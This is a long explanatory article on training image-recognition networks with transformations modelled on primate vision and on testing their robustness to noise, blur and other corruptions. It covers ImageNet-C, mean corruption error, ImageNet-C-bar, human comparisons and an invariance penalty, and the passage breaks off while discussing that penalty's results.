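# Training image networks with transformations modelled on biological vision, and testing their robustness to distortions

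## How visual cortex tolerates distortion and why image networks often do not

Image-recognition networks are computer programs that assign a photograph to a category such as "dog" or "bicycle". The best have rivalled people on clean photographs since about 2015, but many lose accuracy quickly on blurred, noisy or foggy pictures that hardly slow a person down. Human and monkey vision copes with such pictures, so some researchers have tried to build parts of it into training. For instance, they blur or grey the training images roughly as an infant's eye would, or reward a network for responding as steadily as visual cortex does. They hope this will protect the network against distortions that the training did not include.

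### How an image network learns

A network receives a picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, usually sets negative sums to zero, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. A convolutional network applies each small set of weights across the whole picture, so a set that responds to a vertical edge does so wherever the edge is. The last layer gives a probability for each category.

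The weights start out random, and training corrects them. The network processes a small batch of labelled pictures, and a formula called the loss measures how far its probabilities are from the right labels. An algorithm then works backwards through the layers to find how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. One pass through all the training pictures is an epoch. *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance* (Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann, 2019) used a fairly typical small set-up, with nine convolutional layers and 1.3 million weights. Training ran in batches of 128 pictures for 350 epochs on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny training photographs in ten categories. That comes to about 390 corrections per epoch and some 137,000 in all.

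Without augmentation, such a network would process each photograph 350 times in exactly the same form, and could learn to rely on incidental details of its pixels. Augmentation changes the picture each time it is used, for example by shifting, rotating or rescaling it, or by changing its brightness and contrast, while keeping the label the same. The network then has to learn to give the same answer for many versions of a picture, which usually helps it classify new ones.

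The ordinary loss, however, depends only on the label the network gives at the end. It doesn't indicate that two versions of a photograph, seen hundreds of training updates apart, came from the same original. Hernández-García and colleagues tested how this affects the inner layers by measuring invariance, the property that a response stays nearly the same when the image changes but the object in it does not. They compared the difference in activations between a test picture and an altered copy with the typical difference between unrelated pictures. Their network trained with augmentation classified 91.5 percent of test pictures correctly, but its layers were no more invariant than the raw pixels.

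### What changes along the ventral stream

In primates, object recognition depends on the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that runs from primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT). A V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the view, so an object that moves slightly excites a different set of neurons. IT neurons respond to much larger patches, and many still respond most strongly to the same objects when those objects move or appear larger.

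Rust and DiCarlo, in *Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates* (2010), compared populations of neurons in V4 and IT. The IT population distinguished objects better across changes in position, size and surroundings. Part of the gain came from single cells that were less sensitive to such changes, and part from cells whose ranking of objects stayed the same, so that a cell that responded more to one object than another in one place also did so elsewhere. Scrambling a picture while preserving its statistics affected IT cells more than V4 cells, so IT does not gain its tolerance by becoming less discriminating.

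In people, the same progression unfolds over time. Isik, Meyers and colleagues (2014), in *The dynamics of invariant object recognition in the human visual system*, recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head and trained a classifier to identify which object a person was viewing. The classifier could do this from about 60 milliseconds after the picture appeared. It could identify objects across changes in size from around 125 milliseconds and across changes in position from around 150, tolerating small changes earlier than large ones. Over the same period, the source of the signal moved from the back of the brain towards the temporal lobe.

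The evidence is weaker for lighting. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* studied rats, whose visual areas show a similar progression. The highest area recorded gave the best object decoding under changes of position, size, rotation and luminance, but the paper reports a statistically significant advantage over V1 only for the first three.

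Visual noise disrupts cortical responses even more. Emadi and Esteky (2013), in *Neural Representation of Ambiguous Visual Objects in the Inferior Temporal Cortex*, found that as they added noise to a picture, the responses of monkey IT neurons grew weaker, began later and ended sooner. Tolerance is therefore a matter of degree. It is best documented for changes in position and size, whereas engineers usually test networks on noise, blur and fog. Even when IT tolerates changes in an object's position and orientation, its cells still carry information about both, in a form that other areas can read separately from the object's identity.

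In at least one common network, stability under noise and fog shows the opposite trend from visual cortex. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) divided the change in each inner feature of a trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network of 18 layers, by the change in the input image. The share of features with a ratio below a given threshold fell from the early layers to the late ones. The comparison with the cortex is loose, because the brain studies used other measures and mostly other image changes. But the stable features do seem to matter. When Yang and colleagues switched off half of the channels in the network's first stage and fitted a new output layer on clean pictures, the network lost less accuracy on distorted pictures if it kept the more stable half.

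### The properties that researchers borrow

Growing invariance is the property that translates most directly into a training objective. The loss can penalise differences in activations between two versions of the same picture, with a heavier penalty in later layers to imitate the progression from V1 to IT.

Newborns cannot resolve fine detail, and their sight sharpens over months and years. Some researchers suspect that this early blur is useful because it leads the developing visual system to rely on overall shape before fine texture is available. Contrast sensitivity, the ability to detect faint differences between light and dark, also starts low and matures at different rates for coarse and fine patterns. Colour vision is weak at first as well.

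The adult eye is foveated, meaning that vision is sharp only at the point of gaze, and detail and colour fall off towards the edge of the visual field. People compensate by moving their eyes several times a second, so they quickly see the same object with many different combinations of sharp and degraded regions.

Many neurons in V1, the primary visual cortex, respond to edges or stripes of a particular orientation and width, which a fixed mathematical filter can approximate. The same neuron also fires a different number of impulses when the same picture is shown again, and this variation grows with the strength of the response. A modeller can put such filters in front of an image network and add comparable randomness to their output.

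### Corruptions and adversarial perturbations

A corruption is a distortion that was not designed to fool the network. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) sorts the usual ones into noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. It defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set of corruptions, none of which occur in the training data. By this definition, testing a network on noisy images does not measure its corruption robustness if it was also trained on noisy images.

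An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a particular network err. An attacker with access to the weights can use backpropagation, which training uses to lower the loss, to find the change to the pixels that raises the loss fastest. The altered image often looks like the original to a person.

Researchers keep the change small by limiting its size, which is commonly measured in one of two ways. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files store each colour intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an L-infinity bound of 8/255 (on a scale from 0 to 1) lets each value move by at most eight steps. A red intensity of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so it limits the total change but not how that change is spread across the values. A colour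 picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Under an L2 bound of 3, an attacker could move every value by about two steps, or change nine of them from 0 to 255 and leave the rest alone. Fog or heavy noise can exceed both bounds many times over while the object remains easy for a person to recognise.

Adversarial training uses these attacks as training material. For each batch, the procedure searches for the perturbation within the bound that most increases the loss under the current weights, typically in several small steps, and then corrects the weights on the perturbed pictures. In symbols, training looks for weights θ that solve

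min over θ of the average of [ max over δ, with size(δ) ≤ ε, of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where x is a picture, y its label, δ the perturbation, ε the bound, f_θ the network and L the loss. Because the weights keep changing, the procedure has to compute the attacks afresh each time. Ten attack steps per batch make training roughly ten times as expensive, and the trained network usually gives up some clean accuracy, that is, accuracy on undistorted pictures.

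Researchers differ on whether protection against attacks carries over to corruptions. Wang and colleagues cite work in which adversarial noise during training helped against common corruptions. Yang and colleagues expect less of a connection, because fog or blur changes the structure of the whole image while an attack adds fine local noise. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example that suggests protection may not carry over, using one picture at five levels of glass blur, which scrambles neighbouring pixels as frosted glass would. With FARE, an image encoder hardened by adversarial training, the captioning model LLaVA described a table with a vase of flowers at the mildest level. By the third level it described a room with a window, and at the fifth "a window with a reflection of a person". This is only one picture, but it is reason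 enough to measure the two kinds of robustness separately.

### Where current models stand

The largest vision models now train on billions of pictures from the web, and the gap between people and machines on distorted images has partly closed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out one likely reason in *LAION-C*. They easily found pictures with the noise, blur, weather and compression artefacts of ImageNet-C, the standard corruption benchmark, in a web-scale collection, so a good score on that benchmark may reflect training on similar pictures. They then built six deliberately strange distortions, such as pictures rebuilt as mosaics of other pictures or cut into bent vertical strips, and compared 58 vision models with 19 people in a laboratory. The best models equalled or beat the best human observers.

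Smaller models tolerate distortion less consistently. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine openly available models that answer questions about images on 133 kinds and strengths of distortion. On the more visual of its two question sets, most mild distortions lowered accuracy by a point or less. But mild glass blur lowered it by about 8 points on average, compared with 1.6 for a severe change in brightness, and the worst distortions, which resampled or warped the image, lowered it by up to 34. How bad an image looks to a person was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the models lost.

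Models remain weak at basic perception even on undistorted pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them with images. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to succeed on four tries at each of four related questions. Visual errors such as miscounts and misjudged positions made up 73 percent of all wrong answers. Extra reasoning time raised the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on vision. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger shortfall. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6 percent of its visual questions within three tries, and 27.5 percent of the counting questions.

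Both teams selected for difficulty. Kelly's team kept questions that some model had failed, and Su's dropped those that models had mastered, so neither score is an error rate for everyday pictures. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested whether a model can name the type and severity of a distortion, which is a separate skill from recognising an object despite the distortion. The best of 18 models scored 61.9 percent, while a majority vote of three imaging specialists scored 65.7 percent, which suggests that people are not especially good at naming distortions.

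### The argument from biology

The reasoning behind biologically modelled training is that biological vision is robust to distortion and has some property P, so a network trained with P should become robust too. This assumes that P is a cause of the robustness. Brain recordings of the kind described above show that P is present, but they cannot establish that it causes robustness.

Infants may see poorly simply because the retina and its connections take time to mature, in which case copying the blur would not help a network. Even invariance, the most plausible candidate, involves a trade-off. Yang and colleagues used their findings to favour stable features during training, which made a ResNet-50 more accurate on corrupted images but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 75.7 to 74.5 percent.

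A feature of biological vision may also help only in combination with other features. For example, a sharp centre and a degraded surround suit an eye that can move to look elsewhere, but a network limited to one fixed view may just lose information. Similarly, firing in V1 is variable, but later areas receive input from very large numbers of cells, and pooling their activity can average out much of the randomness. A small network may have no equivalent pooling.

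A rival explanation is that adults tolerate distortion because of exposure, not a special property of their visual system. They have spent years looking through rain, dusk, dirty windows and their own unfocused eyes, much as web-trained models have been trained on blurred and compressed photographs. If exposure explains most of this tolerance, training on blurred images should help with blur and do little for noise. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter has to train otherwise identical networks with and without P on data free of the test distortions, and include test distortions that do not resemble P. If the claim is about the order of development, such as from blurred to sharp, the comparison network also needs the same blurred images in shuffled order.

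## Testing a network on distortions it was not trained on

A fair test of robustness needs distortions that are new to the network. Deciding what counts as new has proved difficult, because training images can resemble the distorted test images even when that distortion was not used in training.

### Two noises that look alike to people

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, had people and three well-known networks sort the same pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that cut short further processing, and clicked on a category. They gave 82,880 responses across twelve kinds of image manipulation, with five or six people in most experiments. All three networks had trained on clean photographs from ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million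 labelled training pictures in 1,000 categories.

The networks classified greyscale pictures about as accurately as people did, and low-contrast pictures slightly less accurately. They did much worse than people on noisy, blurred or rotated pictures. Their wrong answers were also concentrated in a few categories. Under strong noise, the 152-layer network ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture as a bottle.

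The team then trained 50-layer networks (ResNet-50) from scratch on distorted pictures. Each network trained on a single distortion beat the human observers on that distortion by a wide margin. On other distortions it usually gained little, and it sometimes did worse than a network trained on ordinary colour pictures. In the most striking failure, a network trained on uniform noise performed close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, and vice versa. Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount between two limits, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white.

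Training on a wider variety of distortions did not help networks handle a new one. Two further networks were each trained on every condition except one of the two types of noise. They became accurate on all eight distortions they were trained on, but got only 11 to 14 percent right on the noise left out. Guessing would give 6.25 percent, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70 percent.

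Geirhos and colleagues had no human data for salt-and-pepper noise, and judged by informal comparison that it affects people similarly to uniform noise. Later evidence supports this judgement. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested 7,718 people online. As the noise grew stronger, accuracy fell in much the same way for uniform noise, Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise, which is a colour version of salt-and-pepper. The 2018 experiment therefore shows that a person's impression that two distortions are similar is a poor guide to whether training on one will help a network with the other. It does not show that training on distortions never transfers, because it used only one network design and about a fifth of ImageNet.

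### ImageNet-C and its two error scores

Researchers needed a common set of test distortions, and Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, supplied one. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, each at five severities:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur.
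- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness.
- Digital effects: changed contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression.

CIFAR-10-C applies the same 15 corruptions to the small images of CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions and ask anyone who does so to state it clearly. They allow training on any other distortion and provide four extra ones for tuning a method before the final test. Gaussian blur is one of the four extras, while defocus blur is one of the 15 test corruptions.

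The usual summary is the mean corruption error (mCE), but two formulas share that name. Let E(c, s) be the percentage of pictures that a network gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The undivided version is a plain average over all 75 combinations:

mCE (undivided) = (1/75) × Σ_c Σ_s E(c, s)

The other version first divides the network's error on each corruption by the error of a reference network:

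mCE (divided) = 100 × (1/15) × Σ_c [ Σ_s E(c, s) / Σ_s E_ref(c, s) ]

The reference is normally AlexNet, a network from 2012. The division stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and a network that does worse can score above 100. A ResNet-50 trained on clean photographs scores 76.7.

An invented example with two corruptions shows why the two versions are not comparable. All figures except the divided scores are percentages of wrong answers.

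| | Noise | Brightness | Undivided mCE | Divided mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 90 | 40 | 65 | 100 |
| Network A | 45 | 40 | 42.5 | 75 |
| Network B | 72 | 20 | 46 | 65 |

Network A has the better undivided score because it makes fewer errors overall. Network B has the better divided score because halving a small error counts as much there as halving a large one. A reader who compared A's undivided score of 42.5 from one paper with B's divided score of 65 from another would think A far better, although their undivided scores differ by only 3.5 points.

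Published figures are easy to confuse in this way. *VITA* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2022) uses the undivided formula for CIFAR and the divided one for ImageNet, and calls both mCE. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both scores for ImageNet-C, but calls only the divided one mCE. One ResNet-50, trained with the augmentation methods AugMix and DeepAugment, has a divided score of 53.6 in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) and an undivided score of 41.0 in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021). Most of the gap comes from the formula, though Mintun's team also generated the corrupted pictures afresh instead of loading the compressed files, which can shift the error slightly.

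Neither version separates tolerance of corruption from general accuracy. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9 percent of clean pictures and AlexNet 43.5 percent, so ResNet-50 starts with a large advantage. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed a relative score, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. ResNet-50 scored 105 on that measure, which means that corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's. Its better mCE came from being a better classifier in general.

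The benchmark also gives evidence on whether protection against adversarial attacks carries over to corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an L-infinity bound of 4/255. Its divided mCE was 94.0, compared with 76.7 for the ordinary network, and it did worse on 13 of the 15 corruptions. Its error on clean images had risen to 46.2 percent, which explains part of the gap. On fog it scored 118, much worse than AlexNet.

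### When training images resemble the test

Most researchers follow the rule and leave the 15 corruptions out of their training. Mintun and colleagues showed in a small experiment that this may not be enough. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with a single type of simple transformation, such as a sideways shift or a change of colour. For every training picture, they overlaid several randomly transformed copies. They tested the networks on motion blur, which was in none of the training sets. Networks trained with geometric transformations clearly outperformed one trained on clean pictures, while colour changes brought no gain. This is probably because overlaying slightly shifted copies of a photograph makes it look much like one taken with a moving camera.

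To measure this kind of resemblance, the team used the last inner layer of a network that had trained on CIFAR-10 with only the default augmentation. Write g(x) for the activations that picture x produces there. The effect of a transformation t is the average change it causes in those activations over 100 pictures:

f(t) = average over x of [ g(t(x)) − g(x) ]

Two transformations are similar if they change the activations in a similar way, even when they work quite differently on the pixels. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

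distance = min over a of ‖ f(a) − average over c of f(c) ‖,

where a runs over 100,000 transformations drawn from the augmentation method and c over 100 random instances of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues call this the minimal sample distance.

The formula uses the closest transformation instead of the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. In one test, the team trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and gradually reduced the share of impulse noise. The error on impulse noise stayed low until that share was almost zero, even though the average training image was by then far from impulse noise.

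The team next trained networks on all 512 combinations of nine simple transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 means that ranking the combinations by distance or by error gives the same order. The relationship was weak for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35).

A correlation across different combinations might have some other cause, so a further experiment used only AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each picture. The team sorted 100,000 AugMix transformations by their distance from the test corruptions and trained networks on subsets. About 100 of the nearest transformations were enough to beat the full method, though the best gain was only about one percentage point. Training on the most distant ones lowered accuracy by around 5 points. Since the method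 was the same throughout, the transformations' resemblance to the test corruptions must have mattered.

### Building a test from unfamiliar distortions

If augmentation methods succeed on ImageNet-C partly because the augmentations resemble its corruptions, they should do worse on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built two test sets to check this, ImageNet-C-bar and CIFAR-10-C-bar (written with a bar over the C). They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, and made each at ten severities that people could still interpret. From these they assembled 100,000 candidate test sets of ten corruptions each. For a network with default training, the average error on each candidate had to be within 1 percent of that on the original benchmark. Without that condition, the search might have picked the most destructive corruptions.

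They then ranked the corruptions by how much each one added to a candidate's distance from the original benchmark, and kept the top ten. The ImageNet version includes checkerboards, concentric waves, sparkles and the wavy refraction of light through water. The CIFAR-10 version includes ripples, lines and a pinch-and-twirl warp. They settled the selection procedure before looking at how the augmentation methods performed, so they did not pick corruptions to make those methods fail.

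The errors below are undivided percentages for a ResNet-50. AutoAugment uses combinations of transformations that an automatic search found to improve clean accuracy. Stylized-ImageNet repaints the training pictures in the styles of artworks, which pushes networks to rely on shape more than texture. Patch Gaussian adds noise inside square patches, and ANT trains on noise that a second network learns to make as damaging as possible. DeepAugment randomly disturbs the inner workings of an image-processing network and passes each picture through it.

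| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over default on ImageNet-C | Gain over default on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
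| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method lost part of its advantage on the new corruptions, but the losses varied widely. Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix kept about 60 percent of its gain and Patch Gaussian about 12 percent. Methods that produce many different kinds of image generally kept more of their gain. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, where the new corruptions raised AugMix's error from 11.1 to 16.0 percent and Patch Gaussian's from 17.0 to 23.8 percent, while the default network's error was about 27 percent on both tests.

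The new corruptions do not seem harder in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks that owe their robustness mainly to other things, such as their design or much larger training sets. Three of them did slightly better on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, one did about the same, and one about a point worse.

The average errors still depend heavily on which corruptions the set contains. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on single-frequency noise by 31 points, but on inverse sparkles by only 2.3. All the methods greatly reduced the error on blue noise, a speckled pattern that is fairly similar to impulse noise even though it is far away by the distance measure. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have average errors of 57.3 and 57.2 percent, almost the same as the default network's 57.4. AugMix's would still be lower, at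 54.3.

### Seen, similar and dissimilar distortions

These experiments suggest dividing test distortions into three groups. Seen distortions were used in training. Similar distortions were not used in training but resemble something that was, and dissimilar distortions do not resemble anything used in training.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving nearer ones more weight. For a network trained on pictures blurred this way, Gaussian blur is a seen distortion. Defocus blur, which imitates an out-of-focus lens, is a similar distortion because it also removes fine detail, though it weights the neighbours differently. Two findings support this grouping. AutoAugment, which includes some Gaussian blurring, is close to defocus blur on the distance measure of Mintun and colleagues, and the participants tested by Shen and colleagues lost accuracy in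 much the same way under both blurs. Added noise is a dissimilar distortion because it adds fine detail instead of removing it.

In a hypothetical example, a network trained on clean pictures gets 60 percent wrong on each of the three distortions. The blur-trained network gets 25 percent wrong on Gaussian blur, 32 percent on defocus blur and 59 percent on noise. Training on blur has lowered the average error by 21 points but barely changed the error on noise. The average over ImageNet-C can mislead in the same way, because four of its 15 corruptions are blurs. An improvement of 28 points on those four alone would lower the undivided mCE by 7.5 points. Readers need the separate results for noise, weather and digital effects to judge whether training on blur has a general benefit.

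The middle group is the hardest to define. Training on one distortion does not always help with a similar one, as the two noises in the 2018 experiment show. Hendrycks and Dietterich also cite an earlier finding by Vasiljevic and colleagues that fine-tuning a network on one type of blur was not enough to make it cope with others. Which distortions are similar may also differ between people and networks. Frosted glass blur affected Shen's participants in much the same way as other blurs, but in the networks of Mintun and colleagues its shuffled pixels acted more like noise, so training with patches of noise helped against it.

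Tuning has the same problem, because the four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich provide closely resemble the ones in the test. A method tuned on them may suit only this benchmark. Mintun and colleagues recommend tuning on one set of distortions and testing on a dissimilar set. Research on adversarial attacks needs similar care, because a fair test adapts the attack to the defence.

### Do synthetic corruptions predict real ones?

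Software generated all the distortions in ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. Taori and colleagues argued in 2020 that gains on images distorted by software are weak evidence of robustness to natural changes. Hendrycks and colleagues replied with several new collections of real pictures. For one, they searched the photo site Flickr for the names of ImageNet objects together with the word "blurry", and gathered 1,000 photographs in 100 categories.

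The methods that helped with synthetic blur also helped with these photographs, and they ranked in a similar order on both tests. A standard ResNet-50 got 65 percent wrong on ImageNet-C's four blurs and 58.7 percent wrong on the real blurry pictures. Training with both DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the error to 45 percent on the synthetic blurs and 51.7 percent on the real ones. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as strong support for synthetic benchmarks. The result is good evidence that such a benchmark can rank methods correctly, but the gain on real photographs was only 7 points, compared with 20 on synthetic blur. The comparison also covers only blur, which ImageNet-C already tests in four forms.

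Their other collections differed more from ImageNet-C, and the results were mixed. On 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects, the same combined training lowered the error from 63.9 to 53.2 percent. On pictures of shop fronts, however, augmentation barely helped when the country changed. A network trained on North American shops got 27.2 percent of new North American pictures wrong and 56.7 percent of French ones. AugMix reduced the French figure only to 55.4 percent, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1 percent.

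Mintun and colleagues suggest that a gain on synthetic corruptions should carry over only to real pictures that differ from the training set in ways similar to those corruptions. Taori's team and Hendrycks's team used different real images, so both could have been right about the images they tested. The explanation fits the results for blur and for French shops, but Mintun and colleagues did not test it on real images.

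### What human observers add

Error scores rank networks against one another, but they do not show how much error is unavoidable. People also fail when a picture has lost nearly all its information. Shen and colleagues therefore measured human accuracy across the full range from intact pictures to those with no visible information left. They rated the damage to each picture with a standard formula for perceived image quality, not by the settings of the software that distorted it.

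By this measure, ImageNet-C leaves large gaps. For nine corruptions that the two tests share, its five severities covered between 33 and 59 percent of the range. It contained almost no pictures with mild Gaussian noise, so two versions of one network looked equally good on ImageNet-C but differed once mild noise was included. None of the networks in the study matched human accuracy over the full range, and the shortfall was greatest for blur. A few of the best networks did better than people on heavily noisy pictures.

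Two papers from 2026 examine the kinds of mistakes as well as their number. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compared people with 18 networks, using the 2018 responses and a second set of about 85,000. It used the categories each system confused to estimate how much information about the correct category that system would need to keep its errors at a given level. If the curve relating information to errors is smooth, performance declines gradually as information is lost. If it bends sharply, performance collapses.

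Most families of networks had more sharply bending curves than people, even after the analysis allowed for differences in accuracy. Networks that recognise objects only from small local patches had the most sharply bending curves, at about 29 times the human value. Vision transformers, a newer design that can relate distant parts of an image directly, did not differ detectably from people on this measure. Networks trained on single distortions or mixtures of noise became more accurate than people, but their curves were smoother than the human one, so distortion training can change how a network fails without making it fail as people do.

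The same three researchers examined one-way confusions, such as often mistaking cats for dogs but rarely dogs for cats, in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026). People showed some imbalance in 71 percent of category pairs, averaging about 4 percentage points. Networks showed it in only 54 percent of pairs, but it averaged 14 points because they tended to give a few answers too often, as ResNet-152 did with "bottle". Training on one distortion or on mixtures of noise cut the average imbalance to 3 points or less, but the share of pairs affected was 50 to 58 percent, still below the figure for people.

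Part of that remaining difference may arise because the specially trained networks were more accurate than people, and a system that makes fewer errors has fewer to spread across categories. The comparison also reuses the 2018 human data, which came from a handful of observers per experiment. Even so, it gives a reason to look beyond average accuracy when researchers claim that biologically modelled training makes a network see more like a person.

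### Newer tests and leading results

Augmentation methods led the corruption benchmarks for a few years. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that searched for changes to image-processing networks that would produce the most damaging training images. Combined with earlier methods, it reached an mCE of 7.83 percent on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 10.90 for AugMix and 8.11 for DeepAugment. On ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and colleagues reported a divided mCE of 44.5 in 2020 for a much larger network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix.

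Large pretrained models then took the lead. By early 2024, DINOv2-giant, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, ranked first on the ImageNet-C leaderboard. It was also among the networks closest to people in the study by Shen and colleagues, but was still less accurate than people over the full range. The best models have since matched or beaten people even on the strange distortions of LAION-C.

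These models perform very well in practice, but their results cannot show why they tolerate distortion, since researchers can rarely check which corruptions a web-scale training set already contains. A small network trained on a known set of pictures will score far lower, but researchers can identify exactly which test distortions are seen, similar or dissimilar. It is therefore better suited to testing whether a property borrowed from biological vision has any effect of its own.

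## Rewarding a network for responding alike to altered copies of an image

In 2019 Hernández-García and colleagues tried to give an image network the ventral stream's growing tolerance by penalising the network when altered copies of the same photograph produced different activations. During training, their software flipped about half of the photographs left to right. It also shifted each one by up to 10 percent of its size, stretched or shrank it by up to 15 percent, rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees, slanted it slightly, and varied its brightness and contrast. None of these transformations adds noise or is meant to blur the picture.

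### Measuring invariance layer by layer

The measurement starts from the distance between two pictures x and y at one layer of the network:

d(x, y) = (1/D) × Σ_k [ f_k(x) − f_k(y) ]²

Here f_k(x) is the k-th activation that picture x produces in the layer, and D is the number of activations. The distance is the average squared difference between the two sets of activations.

Some layers have larger activations than others, so their distances are not comparable. The team therefore divided the distance between a picture x and its altered copy G(x) by the average distance between x and the pictures x_j in the test set:

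score(x) = 1 − d(x, G(x)) / [ average over j of d(x, x_j) ]

Suppose the altered copy lies at a distance of 0.2 from the original, and other pictures lie at an average distance of 0.8. The score is then 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the copy produces exactly the same activations as the original. A score of 0 means the copy is as far from the original as the average unrelated picture, and a negative score means it is even further away.

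The team altered each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures five times, using the training transformations at half their maximum strength. Rotations, for example, were always 11.25 degrees, clockwise or counterclockwise. The team also scored the raw pixels as a baseline, which the network trained with ordinary augmentation did not beat at any depth.

In the doctoral thesis *Data augmentation and image understanding*, Hernández-García (2020) found much the same pattern in two larger networks and on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 training pictures in 200 categories. In one example, the top layer placed six pictures equally far from a reference picture, although some were altered copies of it.

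The result depends partly on how one measures invariance. *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?* (Zaidi, Boix and colleagues, 2020) considered only units that respond clearly to a given picture, since a unit that responds to neither version is invariant but useless. If a unit's activation is a for the clean picture and b for the transformed one, its invariance is 1 − |a − b| / (a + b). By this measure, invariance did increase across the layers of networks trained on both clean and transformed pictures. The two studies used different networks and mostly different transformations, so they do not contradict each other directly. But the squared distance gives most weight to a few strongly active units, whereas the measure of Zaidi and colleagues weights weak and strong units equally once both count as active.

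### How the penalty works

Hernández-García and colleagues put several altered copies of each photograph in the same batch so that the loss could compare them. According to the thesis, they used eight copies for CIFAR-10.

They then computed a ratio at each layer:

L_inv = (average distance between copies of the same photograph) / (average distance between all pictures in the batch)

With the invented distances from above, the ratio would be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Training can lower it by drawing copies of one photograph together or by pushing different photographs apart. Shrinking all the activations would not help, because both distances would shrink by the same factor. (The formula printed in the paper adds up the photographs' averages without dividing by their number. Read literally, it would make the penalty grow with the number of photographs in a batch, although the paper describes it as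 independent of batch size.)

The total loss combines these ratios with the ordinary classification loss L_obj:

L = (1 − α) × L_obj + Σ_l α_l × L_inv at layer l

The weights α_l add up to α, which the team set to 0.1. To imitate the ventral stream, they made the weights grow exponentially with depth, so that the last layer's weight is ten times the first's. With nine layers, the first weight is about 0.003 and the last is about 0.027.

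This growth is the most directly biological part of the method and the least tested. The team mention that distributing the weights in other ways had no significant effect on accuracy. They do not report how invariant the layers became with equal weights, so it is unclear whether copying the ventral stream's progression had any benefit of its own.

### What the penalty changed

Invariance now rose with depth, except at the top layer, where the classification loss probably dominates. In the ordinary network, the ratio kept growing during training, so learning to classify made the responses to altered copies relatively less alike. With the penalty, the ratio grew for the first few epochs and then fell in every layer but the last.

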